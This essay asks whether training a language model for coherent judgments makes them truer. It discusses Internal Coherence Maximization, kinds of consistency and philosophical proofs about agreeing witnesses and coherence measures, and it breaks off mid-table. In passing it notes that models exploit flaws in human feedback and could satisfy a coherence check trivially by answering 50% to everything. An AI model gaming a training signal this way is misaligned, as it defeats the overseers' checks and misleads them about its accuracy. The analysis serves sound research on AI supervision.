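# Does Making an AI System's Judgments More Coherent Make Them More Likely to Be True?

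## What coherence means, and why it might be a guide to truth

Coherence is how well a set of judgments fits together. Detectives and historians rely on it when they trust an account because its parts agree, and philosophers have long argued over whether that trust is justified. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting how text continues, can answer thousands of questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a long proof holds or which of two legal arguments is stronger. It is much easier to see whether the answers contradict one another or change when someone asks again. Developers therefore have a practical reason to ask whether making the answers more coherent would also make them truer.

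Some researchers think that making a model's judgments more coherent makes them more likely to be true. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) point out that models can learn to copy the mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit flaws in human feedback, and that people become less reliable supervisors as tasks get harder. To address this, they propose Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which trains a model on labels it chose itself because they fit together. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) find it surprising that such methods work at all, and ask where the supervision comes from if no person supplies it.

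### How a language model comes to give answers

Training begins with pretraining, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the actual next token would get a higher probability next time. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. Here, "pretrained model" means a model that has had only this training.

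The model's output is a set of probabilities, and the text a user sees is drawn at random according to them. A user who asks for the same sum ten times may get the answer 12 on seven tries and 15 on the other three. Each answer is a sample, and sampling is an easy way to get many reports from one source.

A label is a verdict on an item, such as "correct" on a solution to a maths problem. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, often labelled ones, to fit it to a task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the score usually comes either from a second model that has learned people's preferences or from a rule that compares the answer with a reference answer. Rewarding the model for matching its own most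 frequent answer is attractive because it needs neither. The choice of training signal also matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes earlier gains largely to bigger models and more data, and recent gains increasingly to training after pretraining and to extra computation when the model is used.

Calling any of these outputs true or coherent treats them as judgments, and philosophers dispute whether they are. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself as head chef of a French restaurant. The paper holds a pretrained model's internal states to a different standard, which is how well they help predict the training text. Because that text contradicts itself, a pretrained model that contradicts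 itself may still meet that standard. On this account, fine-tuning for truthfulness can change the standard, and it then makes sense to demand coherence. This is a slight problem for ICM, which takes its judgments of fit from a pretrained model.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we can't infer how a model works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains. Herrmann and Levinstein would call an internal state belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence (which they list separately from accuracy), uniformity and use.

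In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the responses they inferred a single number for each case, which they treated as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the other responses. For the most capable models, it ranked those responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. It did much worse for weaker models. This is enough to treat a capable model's answer as a judgment for practical purposes, whether or not the model really has beliefs. It doesn't show that the judgment is correct, because a model could respond consistently on the basis of a false belief.

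Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a model's judgment that p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of assent by the probability of assent or dissent. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2 and evasive answers the rest, its degree of belief in p is 0.75.

### Five senses of coherence

*Logical consistency* means that no two judgments in the set contradict each other. A model that places Paris in France in one answer and outside France in another violates this standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives an example of a set that easily meets it: Joan is sitting, 2+2=4, tomorrow is Wednesday. Philosophers usually use a slightly stricter standard, that the whole set entail no contradiction. If a model judges that Ann finished a race before Bea, Bea before Cleo, and Cleo before Ann, the three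 judgments cannot all be true, even though any two of them are compatible.

A set of judgments has *mutual support* when each judgment is more probable given the others. The Joan set lacks this. Take instead the beliefs that Moe is wincing, that he is squealing, that he is yelling "that hurts" and that he is in pain. Each is more likely given the rest, though none follows logically from them. Most of the philosophical work on coherence and truth concerns coherence in this sense.

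*Probabilistic consistency* means that stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives rain 90% and no rain 60% breaks these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* warns against confusing this with mutual support, because writers call both "probabilistic coherence". Someone can give "it is raining" 50% and "the street is dry" 40% without breaking these rules, even though each claim makes the other less likely.

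*Self-agreement* means that a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question many times. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia twenty times out of twenty has perfect self-agreement and is wrong every time.

*Mutual predictability* is how well a model can predict each label in a set from all the others. To measure it, Wen and colleagues hide one label at a time, take the probability the pretrained model gives that label after seeing the other labelled items, and add up the logarithms of those probabilities. If twenty sums are accurately labelled right or wrong, a model that sees nineteen of them can infer the rule and predict the last label. Shuffling the labels would remove the rule. But prediction is also trivial if every sum is labelled "correct", so Wen and colleagues add a check for logical consistency.

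Results about one of these properties do not carry over to another, which is easy to forget because the literature uses the same terms for different properties. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. "Self-consistency" alone can mean that explanations stay stable across similar inputs, or that a model's reasoning matches its final answer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) uses it to mean that a model, shown its own output, agrees that the output has the property the prompt asked for. Across ten models, more of this agreement was associated with more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had validated. That finding is about this kind of agreement, not about majority votes or probabilities.

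Models given the same test can also fail at different kinds of coherence. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and gives a certain claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. These numbers imply a 75% chance for the claim (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). The study asked for each number in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer with the calculated one. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording of the question changed, which is closer to a lack of self-agreement, and averaging several answers would shrink them. Many of Gemini's gaps stayed in place under every wording, which is closer to a real breach of probabilistic consistency, and asking again does not help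 with that.

### What "more likely to be true" can mean

How far should a report move the probability of what it reports? Bayes' rule gives the amount, most simply in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

odds after the report = odds before × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if the claim is false)

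Suppose a claim has a 20% probability of being true, and a source asserts such claims 60% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. The ratio of those two rates is 2, so the source's report doubles the odds from 1:4 to 2:4 and raises the probability to about 33%. The claim is still more likely false than true, but the source is partially reliable, which only requires a ratio above 1. A model that answers "yes" to 90% of both true and false claims has a ratio of 1, so its "yes" doesn't change the odds. Whether a second agreeing report doubles the odds again depends on whether the two sources err independently, a central condition in the proofs about witnesses.

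For a set of judgments, "more likely to be true" can refer to the probability that a particular judgment is right, the joint probability that all of them are right, or average accuracy, which is the share of them that are right. The philosophers' proofs mostly concern the joint probability, given that the sources have made their reports. Wen and colleagues mainly measure average accuracy in their experiments.

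Expected accuracy and the probability that every answer is right can rank the same two sets of answers in opposite orders. If 100 answers are each 95% likely to be right, independently of one another, expected accuracy is 95%, but the chance that all 100 are right is about 0.6%. If the 100 answers are instead either all right or all wrong, with even chances, both figures are 50%. Anyone who wants a usable set of labels should strongly prefer the independent answers. Methods that make answers depend on one another can push towards the second kind of set, so a theorem about joint probability does not guarantee better accuracy.

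### Two objections to coherence as a guide

The question here is whether coherence is a test of truth, in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but not the fever itself. This differs from the coherence theory of truth, which holds that a proposition is true because it belongs to a coherent system. That theory has few defenders today. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with the false statement "I am a coffee cup", which coheres with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

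Even as a test of truth, coherence faces an old difficulty known as the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among judgments, so one can check for it without looking at what the judgments are about. A good novel is coherent even though its story is invented. It is therefore unclear why coherence should be a sign of truth.

A further objection, the alternative systems objection, is that for any coherent system there are others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. If coherence were enough to justify belief, it would justify all of them. This problem is easy to reproduce with language models. Wen and colleagues use a check that forbids labelling two different answers to the same question as true. A labelling that marks every answer false passes this check, as the correct labelling does. Another of their checks, for pairs of replies, forbids ranking A above B and also B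 above A. A set of verdicts that passes this check still passes if every verdict is reversed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that lie close to experience. Laurence BonJour gave this role to beliefs that arise involuntarily, as perceptual beliefs do. C. I. Lewis, whose 1946 discussion of agreeing witnesses started the probabilistic study of coherence, held that agreement can make reports more credible only if each report already has some credibility of its own.

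The closest thing a language model has to experience is its pretraining text, written by people living in the world. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point when they ask where the supervision comes from and answer that the signal is already in the pretrained model. This is a reasonable reply to the isolation objection, but a weaker one to the objection from alternative systems, because the same text contains myths and popular errors that many writers repeat consistently. The pretrained model would have to favour the true system over those rivals, and whether it does is an empirical question.

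### Coherence as a sign and as a training target

A researcher can use coherence as a sign of truth, trusting a model's finished answers more when they fit together. A developer can instead use it as a target, training the model so that its answers fit together better. Evidence that the first use works supports the second less than it seems to.

Potash's measurements show that coherence can be a sign of accuracy. Within each of the seven models, larger gaps between the direct and the calculated probability went with larger errors against the known true probability, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when two estimates of the same number disagree, at least one must be wrong. But both can be wrong by the same amount, so a small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model in the test, had an average gap of 0.08 on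 a logarithmic scale of odds and an average error of 0.34. Incoherence is therefore stronger evidence of a mistake than coherence is of truth.

A model trained to close the gap could do so by becoming more accurate, but it could also answer 50% to everything. It would then give a 50% chance that the source is careful, and a 50% chance that the claim is true whether the source is careful or careless. These answers satisfy the law of total probability exactly, but they are useless. A developer can rule out this solution, as Wen and colleagues rule out uniform labels, but the problem is more general. Potash's correlations come from models that nobody had trained to pass the test. Training on the test changes the process that produces the answers, so the correlations may not hold afterward, much as agreement between witnesses loses its value once someone pays them to agree. *Existing LLMs Are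 Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks (2025)* introduces methods for repairing inconsistent answers to simple questions about time and space, but reports finding no effective way to make the answers agree with reality at the same time.

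## Proofs about agreeing witnesses: when agreement raises the probability of truth

C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several people tell the same story without having spoken to one another, their agreement can make the story highly probable, even if it was unlikely to begin with. This can happen even when none of the witnesses is very trustworthy and each report does little to support the story. His reason was that a witness who makes things up could tell any of a huge number of false stories, so two such witnesses will rarely hit on the same one unless they settled on it in advance, in which case their agreement proves nothing. Lewis compared agreement by chance to drawing a marble from a very large collection, again and again, and getting the only white one each time.

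Lewis required the reports to be independent and each to have some credibility of its own. According to Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth by meeting to straighten out their stories. The second condition mainly concerned memory. If nothing connected our memories with the past, he argued, fitting together would make them no more believable than a daydream.

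In 1985 Laurence BonJour accepted that the witnesses must be independent but denied that each needs some initial credibility. He wrote that Lewis's own example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He thought that if enough independent witnesses agree, truth-telling is the only explanation left, even if every one of them is a habitual liar. This mattered to BonJour because he was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together rather than by a foundation of beliefs that need no support. If agreement can only increase credibility that is already there, something other than coherence must supply the initial credibility.

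Suppose ten people, including Smith, are under equal suspicion of a robbery, so the probability that he did it is 10% before anyone testifies. Each witness names Smith with probability 0.6 if he is guilty and 0.3 if he is innocent. How probable is his guilt after one, three or ten witnesses have named him?

### Why worthless witnesses stay worthless

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that BonJour was wrong about two witnesses who say the same thing, at least if his claim means what it seems to mean. Olsson proved a more general result in 2002. Write A for the claim that Smith did it, and E1 and E2 for the reports of two witnesses who name him. P(X | Y) is the probability of X given Y. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute is about whether three conditions can hold together:

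- **Conditional independence:** P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A), and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).
- **No individual credibility:** P(A | E1) = P(A), and P(A | E2) = P(A).
- **Justification by coherence:** P(A | E1, E2) > P(A).

BonJour needs all three. Lewis has to deny that this is possible.

Conditional independence means that, once we know whether Smith did it, learning what one witness said doesn't change the probability of what the other will say. When we don't know, one report can still make the other more likely. Before anyone speaks, the chance that the second witness will name Smith is 33% (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3). After the first witness names him, it rises to about 35%, because Smith is now a little more likely to be guilty. Olsson warns against requiring that the *contents* of the reports be independent, since two witnesses who said the same thing could then never count as independent.

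If hearing E1 leaves the probability of A unchanged, Bayes' rule implies that the first witness is equally likely to name Smith whether he is guilty or innocent. Suppose each of the two witnesses names Smith with probability 0.3 in either case.

Conditional independence allows the probabilities to be multiplied:

P(E1, E2 | A) = P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

P(E1, E2 | not-A) = P(E1 | not-A) × P(E2 | not-A) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

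The two results are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds on Smith's guilt stay at 1 to 9. This contradicts the third condition. The result doesn't depend on the figure 0.3 or on there being only two witnesses. If ten worthless witnesses independently name Smith, the probability of his guilt is still 10%.

Olsson's version also covers witnesses who say different things that fit together. Helen says that Robert has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Each claim makes the other more probable, so the claims support each other. Suppose that each report depends directly only on the fact it is about, and that neither is evidence for that fact. Then Helen is equally likely to make her report whether or not Robert has a gun, and Peter is equally likely to make his whether or not Robert is a professional criminal. The probability of hearing both reports is therefore the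 same whether both claims are true, both are false, or only one is true, so hearing them doesn't change the probability that both claims are true.

### What a little reliability adds

Now restore the original witnesses, who name Smith with probability 0.6 if he is guilty and 0.3 if he isn't. Each report doubles the odds, and conditional independence again allows multiplication:

odds after n agreeing reports = (1 ÷ 9) × 2ⁿ

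With one report, the odds that the claim is true are 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. With three agreeing reports, the odds are 8 to 9, or 47%. The probability rises to 78% with five reports and 99% with ten.

The same reasoning works for any partially reliable witnesses. Each report multiplies the claim's odds by a number above 1, so two conditionally independent reports together must support the claim more than either does alone. This isn't guaranteed without conditional independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that two pieces of evidence can each support a conclusion but together give it no support or even count against it.

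So Lewis was right on the main point. After one report Smith is still probably innocent, but after ten his guilt is close to certain. In Olsson's account, witnesses must also be less than fully reliable for agreement to raise the probability of truth. If a witness is never wrong, the first report already makes the claim certain.

Lewis also thought that the initial credibility of our memories couldn't be given a figure and didn't need one, as long as it was above zero. Olsson objects that the final probability depends on how reliable the reports are as well as on how well they agree. Suppose that each witness names Smith with probability 0.33 if he is guilty and 0.30 if he is innocent. These witnesses are partially reliable, but ten who agree raise the probability of his guilt only to 22%, and it would take 72 to pass 99%. Someone who knows only that the witnesses are better than useless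 can't tell whether their agreement is strong evidence or weak. Olsson concludes that Lewis's defence of memory ends in scepticism, because by Lewis's own account nobody can supply the missing figure. Anyone who relies on agreement between a language model's answers has a similar problem, but they can sometimes estimate how reliable the answers are by testing the model on questions whose answers are known.

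### When the witnesses may have copied

If the witnesses are all known to be repeating one source, ten reports make their claim no more probable than one report does. Olsson cites a proof of this by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In practice, people are usually unsure whether witnesses have copied.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that all the witnesses are repeating one source, who is no more reliable than any of them, and an 80% chance that they are independent. The probability that three witnesses all name Smith is then:

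if he is guilty: 0.8 × 0.6³ + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.173 + 0.120 = 0.293

if he is innocent: 0.8 × 0.3³ + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.022 + 0.060 = 0.082

The ratio is about 3.6, compared with 8 for three independent witnesses, so the probability of Smith's guilt is 29%. With ten witnesses, the first term in each sum is almost zero, leaving 0.125 and 0.060. The ratio falls to about 2.1 and the probability to 19%.

| Witnesses, all naming Smith | Guilt, if they are worthless | Guilt, if they are partially reliable and independent | Guilt, with a 20% risk of copying | Chance that they copied, given that they agree |
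|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% | 26% | 41% |
| 3 | 10% | 47% | 29% | 64% |
| 5 | 10% | 78% | 25% | 89% |
| 10 | 10% | 99% | 19% | 99% |

After the third witness, each additional witness who agrees makes Smith's guilt *less* probable. Witnesses who copy each other always agree, whereas independent witnesses would each name Smith only 60% of the time even if he were guilty, so ten of them would rarely all name him. Long agreement is therefore strong evidence of copying, and once copying is nearly certain, ten reports provide only about as much evidence of Smith's guilt as one.

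Even a small risk is enough to do this. With a 1% chance of copying, the probability of guilt peaks at 63% with five witnesses and falls to 31% with ten. Olsson says that a tiny influence of one report on another weakens the effect of agreement without cancelling it. That is true here for the first few witnesses but misleading for large numbers of them.

One dissenting witness makes the reports less coherent but much better evidence against Smith. If nine of the ten witnesses name him and the tenth doesn't, the ten can't all have been repeating the same source, and the probability that he is guilty is 97%.

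These figures assume that either all the witnesses copied or none did. If only some of them might have copied, the probability would fall less sharply, and if the single source were very reliable, it would settle at a higher level. In every case, agreement supports a claim only to the extent that the witnesses would have been unlikely to agree if the claim were false.

It is doubtful that ten samples from one language model count as independent witnesses. Suppose the model has picked up a popular error and answers some question wrongly nine times out of ten. The samples are independent given that tendency, but conditional independence here means independence given the *truth*, and the shared tendency still connects them. Ten matching samples mostly show what the model tends to answer, so they are closer to one witness asked ten times than to ten witnesses. Samples from different models might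 be more independent, depending on how many errors the models share.

### What counts as having no credibility

BonJour's defenders accept the algebra in the proof but dispute its definitions. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), argues that BonJour meant something different by "no credibility". The theorem compares the probability of a claim after a report with its probability before. On Roche's reading, BonJour compared the probability after the report with 50%, so a report has no credibility if it is as likely to be false as true, and negative credibility if it is more likely to be false.

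The two definitions give different results when the claim starts out improbable. In the main example, a single report leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 18%, so each witness has negative credibility in BonJour's sense, yet ten of them together raise it to 99%. On this reading, BonJour was right and didn't need to disagree with Lewis.

Roche's own case has ten suspects and witnesses who are as likely to be liars as truth-tellers. Suppose that a liar picks one of the nine wrong names at random. Then a witness names Smith, one of the suspects, with probability 1/2 if Smith is guilty and 1/18 if he is innocent. One report multiplies the odds of guilt by nine and raises the probability from 10% to 50%, and a second independent report raises it to 90%. A witness would be worthless in the theorem's sense only if they were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Much of the appeal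 of BonJour's view probably comes from cases like this, where witnesses who seem to have no credibility actually have plenty.

Olsson, whom Roche quotes, answers that this concedes the point to Lewis. If each report already has some credibility when we don't know whether its source is reliable, then BonJour's theory has lost the feature that was supposed to set it apart. In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Olsson also calls the 50% definition non-standard and suggests that it may be more charitable to think BonJour didn't hold it.

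Roche replies that a coherentist has to deny only that a belief can be *justified* without support from other beliefs. Take Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York but has no reason to think himself clairvoyant. A coherentist can call his belief unjustified and still admit that it makes it more probable that the President is there. This may well save coherentism as a theory of justification, but it doesn't help anyone who wants coherence to lead to truth by itself, because it is Norman's clairvoyance that makes his belief a good sign. BonJour eventually gave up coherentism for foundationalism.

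Huemer, who had published the original refutation, changed his mind as well. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, argues that coherentists can reject the assumptions behind it. He explains why in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, his summary of a 2011 paper of the same name. The independence condition was there to exclude a witness who asks what the other is going to say and repeats it, and a weaker condition can do that. It is enough, he argues, that once the first witness has named Smith, the second is more likely to name him if he is guilty than if he is innocent:

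P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not-A)

With this condition, witnesses whose individual testimony is worthless can still provide evidence by agreeing. Suppose each of two witnesses names Smith 30% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. If he is innocent, their answers are independent, but if he is guilty, they always give the same answer. Both then name him with probability 0.3 if he is guilty and 0.09 if he is innocent, so their agreement raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 27%. Lewis's own definition of independence allows this, since it requires independence only if the claim is false. Olsson thinks that definition is too weak.

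Huemer noticed an awkward consequence. In such cases it also counts as evidence against Smith if *neither* witness names him. In the example, both stay silent with probability 0.7 if he is guilty and 0.49 if he is innocent, so their silence raises the probability of his guilt to 14%. To avoid this, Huemer also changed the definition of no credibility. A witness now lacks it if the probability of guilt stays the same when that witness names Smith *and the other one doesn't*:

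P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A | E2, not-E1) = P(A)

These two conditions are compatible with justification by coherence, and they don't make silence incriminating.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Olsson replies that conditional independence is a powerful idea with many other uses, including in Bayesian networks (diagrams that computer scientists use to reason about probabilities), and that the original definition of no credibility is the usual one. Giving them up saves coherentism by separating it from the way people ordinarily apply probability theory. He adds that a critic could call the defence incomplete, since Huemer shows only that justification by coherence is *compatible* with the new conditions. In fact, a few lines of algebra show that justification by coherence follows from those conditions.

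A more serious problem with the new definition is that witnesses who meet it still have individual credibility in the old sense. Suppose the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10% when only one witness names him but rises when both do. The probability of guilt given the first witness's report, before anyone knows what the second will say, is a weighted average of those two cases, so it must be above 10%. For example, suppose both witnesses name Smith with probability 0.4 if he is guilty and 0.1 if he is innocent, and each names him alone with probability 0.2 either way. This meets Huemer's conditions, but the total probability that a given witness names Smith is 0.6 if he is guilty and 0.3 if he is innocent, exactly as with the partially reliable witnesses in the main example. Huemer's definition is a better description of what BonJour may have had in mind, but it doesn't provide a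 way to get truth from sources that have no connection to it.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy 2013) identifies another exception: the impossibility result does not apply when the testimonies agree on incidental details. Two witnesses' reports that Smith wore a green hat may be connected through the real colour of the hat, even for someone who already knows whether he is guilty. This fits the practice of detectives, who give more weight to a shared odd detail than to a shared accusation.

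### Agreement as evidence about the witnesses

Both Lewis and BonJour thought that surprising agreement shows something about the witnesses as well as about the claim. Olsson built a model to capture this, which Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, sets out. Either all the witnesses stood near the crime and are perfectly reliable, or all stood far away and name suspects at random. Write r for the probability that they are reliable and p for the prior probability that the man they name is guilty. After two matching reports, the probability that he is guilty is:

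(r + p²(1 − r)) ÷ (r + p(1 − r))

If r is zero, this equals p, so the agreement leaves the probability of guilt unchanged. If r is above zero, agreement raises that probability, but so does a single report. Olsson's conclusion still holds even though the witnesses' agreement can now change how reliable they seem.

The model also suggests why BonJour's view is so tempting. Witnesses can have some credibility from the start, but too little to notice in a single report. Suppose there are ten suspects and one chance in a thousand that the witnesses are reliable. One report raises the probability of Smith's guilt only from 10% to 10.09%, but three matching reports raise it to 18%, four to 55% and five to 92%.

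Poston accepts the theorem but disputes what philosophers have taken from it. The theorem requires that individual reports carry weight if their agreement does, but not that they carried weight *before* anyone noticed the agreement. Poston once saw an odd shadow in his toddler's bedroom, later heard the child say something like "snake", and then heard his daughter say it during a game. He connected these events only after the third, and a search turned up a snake. In his view, noticing the agreement led him to see that each event had been evidence all along.

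Probability theory makes this hard to express if he began certain that the reports were noise, because under the standard rule for updating, no evidence can change a probability of zero. Poston compares this to someone who assumes a coin is fair and then sees 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. The sensible response is to go back and revise the assumption, and Poston borrows a rule from the philosopher Christopher Meacham that permits this. Critics told Poston that an ideal reasoner would have given the snake slightly more credence from the start, and the one-in-a-thousand calculation supports them. His account is a plausible description of how people come to trust a source. But revising an assumption doesn't make noise informative, and if the toddler's remark had no connection with the snake, treating the fit between them as evidence would have been a mistake.

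A more radical option is to stop using probability. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard in which a set of claims scores one point for each explanatory link between accepted claims and one for each conflict resolved by accepting one side and rejecting the other. With a single witness, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" both score 2, so the report gives no reason to prefer either. With two witnesses, the highest-scoring set of claims, at 12 points, has both witnesses truthful and independent. This matches the pattern BonJour described, in which one report has no effect and two have a clear effect.

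Poston argues that the probabilistic proof goes wrong by holding the witnesses' lack of credibility fixed even after they are found to agree. He grants that the proof is right about some cases, such as two witnesses who each toss a coin to decide what to say. Their agreement is no evidence that their reports are true, and Thagard's model gives the same result when it leaves out the hypothesis that they are telling the truth. The result therefore depends on which hypotheses the model includes. In the main case, Poston includes "truthful" as a possible explanation and gives it the same standing as "misleading". This allows for a connection between the reports and the facts, which is what Lewis asked for.

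The margin is also only one point. By Poston's scoring rule, the claim that both witnesses are misleading and have colluded scores 11, and the claim that they are truthful and independent scores 12. The extra point comes from a separate piece of evidence, that nobody saw the witnesses in contact, which only independence explains. Without that evidence, the two claims tie at 11.

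## Proofs about measures of coherence: why the more coherent set is not always the more probable

The robbery witnesses all say the same thing, so their reports fit together as well as possible. Most sets of judgments contain different claims that fit together only to some degree. Philosophers call coherence *truth-conducive* if, when two such sets come from equally reliable sources, the more coherent set is always more likely to be true. To decide whether it is, they needed a way to measure coherence, and two separate proofs suggest that coherence is not truth-conducive under any useful measure.

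### Three measures of coherence

These measures concern agreement and mutual support among claims. They use only the probabilities that the claims have before anyone reports them. The simplest is the joint probability, P(X and Y). Relative overlap, which Glass and Olsson each proposed in 2002, divides this by the probability that at least one of the claims is true:

P(X and Y) ÷ P(X or Y)

Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, divides it by what the joint probability would be if the claims had nothing to do with each other:

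P(X and Y) ÷ (P(X) × P(Y))

Shogenji's ratio is above 1 when two claims support each other, exactly 1 when they are independent, and below 1 when they count against each other.

Suppose again that ten people, including Smith, Jones and Brown, are equally likely to be the robber.

| What the two witnesses say | Joint probability | Relative overlap | Shogenji's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: "Smith did it" | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
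| "Smith or Jones did it" and "Smith or Brown did it" | 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Both: "Smith, Jones or Brown did it" | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |

Joint probability is a poor measure of coherence because it gives the same score to two witnesses who both name Smith and to two whose stories only partly match. Olsson (2005) rejects it for this reason in *The Impossibility of Coherence*. He thinks relative overlap measures how well the claims agree, while Shogenji's ratio measures how striking the agreement is.

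Relative overlap and Shogenji's ratio can rank two cases in opposite orders. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) imagine witnesses who report that Mr A and Ms B both went to a party. In one version, Mr A has a 90% chance of going, and Ms B, who avoids him, has a 60% chance if he goes and 90% if he doesn't. In the other, he has only a 10% chance of going, and Ms B, who likes his company, has a 50% chance if he goes and 10% if he doesn't. The two reports surely fit together better when she likes him, and Shogenji's ratio is higher in that version, at 3.6 against 0.95. Relative overlap is higher when she avoids him, at 0.55 against 0.26, mainly because both are likely to go anyway.

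### Tweety the penguin

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence isn't truth-conducive, however one measures it. People often make a story more coherent by adding a claim that explains the rest. But an extra claim can never raise the probability that *all* the claims are true, and usually lowers it. Klein and Warfield illustrated this with a detective story, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin.

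Suppose that before anyone speaks, Tweety has a 48% chance of being a bird that flies, 1% of being a penguin, 1% of being another flightless bird, 49% of being a flightless animal that isn't a bird, and 1% of being a flying animal that isn't a bird, such as a bat. The probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2%, and the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird and a penguin is 1%. Adding Rick's claim that Tweety is a penguin therefore raises Shogenji's ratio from 0.08 to 3.9 but halves the joint probability.

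Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that Klein and Warfield had compared the wrong probabilities. Jane, Carl and Rick's reports are evidence, so we should compare the probability of two claims given two reports with the probability of three claims given three reports. Suppose that each person is ten times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false, and that they err independently. Then the probability that Jane and Carl are both right is 17% given their two reports, and the probability that all three are right is 48% given all three reports. Rick's report would be very surprising unless Tweety were a penguin, and if Tweety is a penguin, Jane and Carl are right too. So, given the reports, the larger set is both more coherent and more probable.

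This reply refutes Klein and Warfield's argument but doesn't show that their conclusion is false. The Tweety example is also a problem for relative overlap, which falls from 0.020 to 0.010 when Rick's report is added. Adding a claim can never raise relative overlap, because it can't raise the probability that all the claims are true or lower the probability that at least one is. Hartmann and Trpin repair the measure by dividing the overlap by what it would be if the claims had the same individual probabilities but were independent. With the numbers above, Rick's report raises their measure from 0.06 to 3.0, where 1 is neutral. An earlier repair averages the overlap between groups of claims within the set, but for twenty claims it needs more than 1.7 billion calculations.

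### Bovens and Hartmann's theorem

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) test every measure of coherence at once. They start with a formula for the probability that all the claims in a set are true, given that a separate source has reported each one.

Every source makes its report with probability p if its claim is true and q if it is false. The sources are conditionally independent, so each report depends only on whether its own claim is true. The ratio x = q ÷ p is 0 for a source that never reports a falsehood and 1 for an uninformative one. For the partially reliable robbery witnesses, x is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5.

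Now suppose that exactly i of the n claims are false. Then i sources have reported something false and the others have reported something true, so the probability of getting all n reports is:

pⁿ⁻ⁱ × qⁱ = pⁿ × xⁱ

Write aᵢ for the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false. Adding up the cases gives the total probability of getting the reports:

pⁿ × (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

The case in which every claim is true contributes pⁿ × a₀ to this total. Bayes' rule divides that contribution by the total, and pⁿ cancels:

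P(all true | all reported) = a₀ ÷ (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

For two witnesses who both name Smith, a₀ is 0.1, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 0.9, because their claims are either both true or both false. With x at 0.5, the formula gives 31%, the same figure we get by multiplying the odds. The formula also gives the figures for Tweety.

Bovens and Hartmann then compare two sets of three claims, which we can call A and B.

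| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Posterior at x = 0.1 | Posterior at x = 0.2 | Posterior at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
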